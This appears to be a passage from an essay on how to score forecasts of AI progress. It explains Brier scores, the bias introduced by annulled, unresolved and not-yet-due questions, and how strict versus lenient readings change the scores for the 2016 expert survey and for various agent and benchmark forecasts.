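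Of these 18 questions, one resolved Yes, two resolved No and one resolved to a date. Two ended as neither Yes nor No. Seven were unresolved when their status was last known. The other five have passed their deadlines, but their outcomes are unknown.

These questions are not a random sample. People argue at length about questions with troublesome wording, which makes those questions easier to find and more useful as examples. The table therefore can't show what share of all agent questions fail to resolve, or whether forecasters are generally too optimistic.

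### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. For a binary question, it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of Yes and o is 1 if the question resolves Yes and 0 if it resolves No. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better.

For example, someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Saying 50% every time guarantees a score of 0.25. Choosing probabilities at random gives an average of 0.33.

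A market that resolves to a percentage needs an extra scoring rule. The front-end market, for example, resolved to 25%. If the outcome o is set to 0.25, a trader who said 25% gets a perfect score of 0, although nobody established whether AI could do the work. A scorer could also treat the resolution as a 25% chance of Yes, which gives that trader an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or about 0.19. Both methods rank the traders in the same order, but the first makes the question look unusually well forecast.

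### When annulled questions would have changed the score

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of ten events involving agents. Five of the events happen, but the platform annuls the questions about three of them because the wording doesn't make clear how much human help was allowed.

| | Scored questions only | All ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Events that happened | 2 of 7 (29%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
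| Brier score for saying 30% | (2 × 0.49 + 5 × 0.09) / 7 = 0.20 | (5 × 0.49 + 5 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.29 |
| Brier score for saying 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On the seven scored questions, the forecaster looks well calibrated, which means that events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. But half of all ten events happened, so the forecasts were much too low. The annulments also make this forecaster look better than someone who said 50% every time, even though that person did better across all ten questions.

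Annulments of questions about agents may remove successes more often than failures, because disputes usually start when an agent has done something impressive. If no agent comes close to doing the job, the answer is No under every reading of the criteria, and nobody needs to settle what "alone" means.

Annulling questions that would have resolved No makes forecasters whose probabilities were too high look more accurate. If a forecaster says 70% ten times, five of the events happen, and the platform annuls three of the five failures, the scored record has five successes out of seven, or 71%. The Brier score improves from 0.29 to 0.20. Failures are most likely to be annulled when the question doesn't make clear how it could resolve No, or when the organisation that was supposed to report the result stops doing so.

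One survey asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. According to Epoch AI, the median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose. The fourth forecast was 40% for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category, so that question could not be resolved.

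The Brier score for the three settled questions is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. With the fourth question included, the score would be 0.23 if the answer had been No and 0.28 if it had been Yes, so whether the forecasts beat a constant 50% depends on the missing answer. Four questions are too few to judge skill, but the same calculation works for longer records. A scorer can fill in the missing answers first in the forecaster's favour and then against the forecaster, and publish both results. For the ten invented questions at 30%, this gives a range from 0.17 to 0.29.

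### Questions that are not due yet

Scores on questions that ask when an event will happen can be misleading even if nobody annuls any of the questions, because questions about events that happen early resolve first. If 100 abilities each have a 10% chance of arriving in any year until they do, forecasters who know this will give each one a median arrival about six and a half years away. After three years, about 27 will have arrived, all before the median. Anyone who scores only those 27 will conclude that the forecasters' dates were too late, although the forecasts were exactly right.

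The remedy is to choose a date and check what probability the forecasters gave to each event happening by then. This method also counts the 73 abilities that have not arrived, and the forecast of 27% matches the share that arrived.

Question writers can also make it less likely that a success goes unrecognised. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* allows a committee to decide by majority vote that a system qualifies. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author.

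A forecasting record can be far from complete while some questions are still open. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) studied 111 questions that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. Not all of the other 42 were unresolved because of bad wording, since some questions looked more than six years ahead and were not yet due.

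Most of these questions asked for a number, and Prieto checked how much of each forecast's probability lay below the true value. If forecasters have no bias, the true values should be spread evenly through their distributions. If most fall near the top, the forecasters underestimated progress.

Prieto found no bias across the whole set, but this concealed errors in opposite directions. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that could have been chance. A different mix of resolved questions could therefore have produced a different overall result.

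The forecasts were only modestly accurate. Prieto used a logarithmic score, which rewards forecasters for putting more probability near the true value and gives zero for spreading it evenly over the whole range. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, but the average score was 0.70, well below the 2.17 for all numerical and date questions on Metaculus. Accuracy was not clearly lower for questions with horizons of about two years than for those with horizons of less than a year, but this is weak evidence about the longest questions.

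These results are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the forecasts came due before ChatGPT's release or soon afterwards, and none of the four categories measured whether an agent could do a job alone. Prieto also doubted that some of the indicators measured AI progress at all. For example, the number of papers published in six months may depend on conference deadlines.

### Strict and lenient verdicts on the 2016 survey

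The 2016 survey of AI researchers included vague milestones that no platform could annul, so anyone scoring the forecasts has to decide whether each milestone was met.

In February 2023, a researcher at Rethink Priorities did this for 32 narrow tasks, including folding laundry, winning at StarCraft and writing good Python code. The survey had asked when each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. As in the 2023 survey, "feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could do the task within a year, even if none chose to.

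Nobody can directly observe whether AI could do a task, so the researcher looked for public evidence that an AI had done it. This test was stricter than the survey's definition. The experts had given a 90% chance that AI would be able to beat people at the game Angry Birds within six years, but the researcher found no sign that it had. The researcher thought this was mainly because no laboratory had seriously tried.

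The researcher counted ten milestones that AI had met, while the experts had expected about nine. The experts' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. The method was rough because it rounded each forecast down to the last percentage that the experts had given. For example, a milestone with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10%, even though more than five years had passed.

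The most instructive disagreement was over the words "given only" in the Python milestone. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought language models didn't count, because of what they had seen in training. The researcher thought "given" referred to what the system receives when somebody asks it to do the task. Another milestone described a StarCraft player "given a video of the screen", and nobody would take that to mean the player could learn only from that video.

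The researcher's reading seems more natural, but it isn't necessary to choose one before scoring the forecasts. Anyone can recalculate the score from the 32 forecasts and verdicts:

| Verdicts | Milestones met | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict on Python: not met | 9 | 0.19 |
| As published | 10 | 0.21 |
| Lenient on high-school essays as well: met | 11 | 0.24 |

The essay verdict depended partly on timing, because Microsoft had not fully released its Bing chatbot when the researcher stopped counting.

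Judging the Python milestone strictly improves the experts' score. They had given it only a 10% chance of being met by then, so their squared error is 0.01 if it resolves No and 0.81 if it resolves Yes. A safer conclusion than the exact score is that, in all three versions, the experts did better than they would have if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner or later.

Counting the milestones met can hide such changes. After reading comments, the researcher changed StarCraft from met to not met, and explaining how to play a computer game from not met to met. The total stayed at ten, but the Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score because its forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 either way. The whole increase came from the other milestone, which had a forecast of 10%.

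In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander scored the same survey separately and also judged the experts' overall expectations "just right". But he thought their success looked like luck after the next survey, in 2022, when experts predicted that several milestones were five years away and ChatGPT met them within months.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, already publishes strict and lenient scores together. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Its success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partly right predictions. Neither figure measures calibration, which would require a probability for each prediction. A 48% success rate is impressive if the predictions seemed unlikely when they were made, but poor if they seemed almost certain.

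### Scoring numbers instead of words

Some scorers avoid many of these arguments by using quantities that others already measure. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with benchmark results, METR's time horizons and company revenue. In 2025, Todd predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. Most forecasters on the same panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It did so in April.

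Scoring these forecasts didn't require deciding what "reliably" meant, and the errors were too large for small measurement problems to explain. The errors are therefore good evidence that forecasters underestimated progress on those measures, but weaker evidence about the agent questions, since a high score in mathematics doesn't show that an agent can run a shop.

The choice of forecasts also affects a review's conclusions. In a review of predictions about 2025, Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata, found that most overestimated AI. The predictions included a claim that the agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Taylor noted that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Todd reduced this selection bias by relying more on panels in which everyone answered the same questions.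 Todd's review also covered most of 2026, so both reviews can be right.

Combining scores takes some judgement even when the quantities are measured. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, published in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a self-assessment, estimates that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, giving each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. The figures differ largely because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the equal weighting was meant to keep from dominating the result.

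There was also a choice of which forecast to score, because the original graph of coding time horizons contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as the curve the model should have produced. The first figure is the fairer test of what readers were told, and the second is more useful for judging the model. Both were published, so readers can choose between them.

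### Scoring an old agent question

A scorer can treat an old question about agents in much the same way:

1. Record the official outcome and its date, and choose a forecast from a stated time. A forecast from the last week mostly reflects news that everyone has seen.
2. Give a verdict under each reading that the text permits, and state what evidence would change it. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It also separates predictions that are wrong from those that are open or too early to grade.
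3. Score the forecast under each reading. For a set of questions, apply the strict readings to all of them and then the lenient readings to all of them, so that nobody can pick whichever reading helps the forecasters on each question.
4. Report whether the conclusion changes, and list the annulled and unresolved questions separately.

Judged by the official resolution date, forecasters on the Metaculus question *When will programs write programs for us?* were much too slow. Metaculus still gave the community a baseline score of 9.3, slightly better than the zero an uninformative forecast would get.

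A stricter reading would require that someone who can't program can get a whole working app from an AI. People were doing this by late 2025, about a year before the forecast's median and well inside the middle half of its distribution. The forecast also assigned about 7% probability per year between March 2023 and the median, up from an average of about 4% per year before that. Under this reading, the forecasters did quite well, so the official result is weak evidence that they expected AI to do whole programming jobs too late.

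For a binary question, the same disagreement can turn a good score into a very bad one. In February 2025, Grugett's market on small features, a comparison case, stood at 80%. The official Yes gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.04. A scorer who required a measured 90% success rate, and resolved the question No without one, would give it 0.64. Any conclusion about the traders from this question alone therefore depends on how the scorer reads the criteria.

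In a set of 20 questions, changing that one verdict would move the average score by only 0.03, but that is more than half the gap between the 2016 experts' score and the score they would have had if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long.
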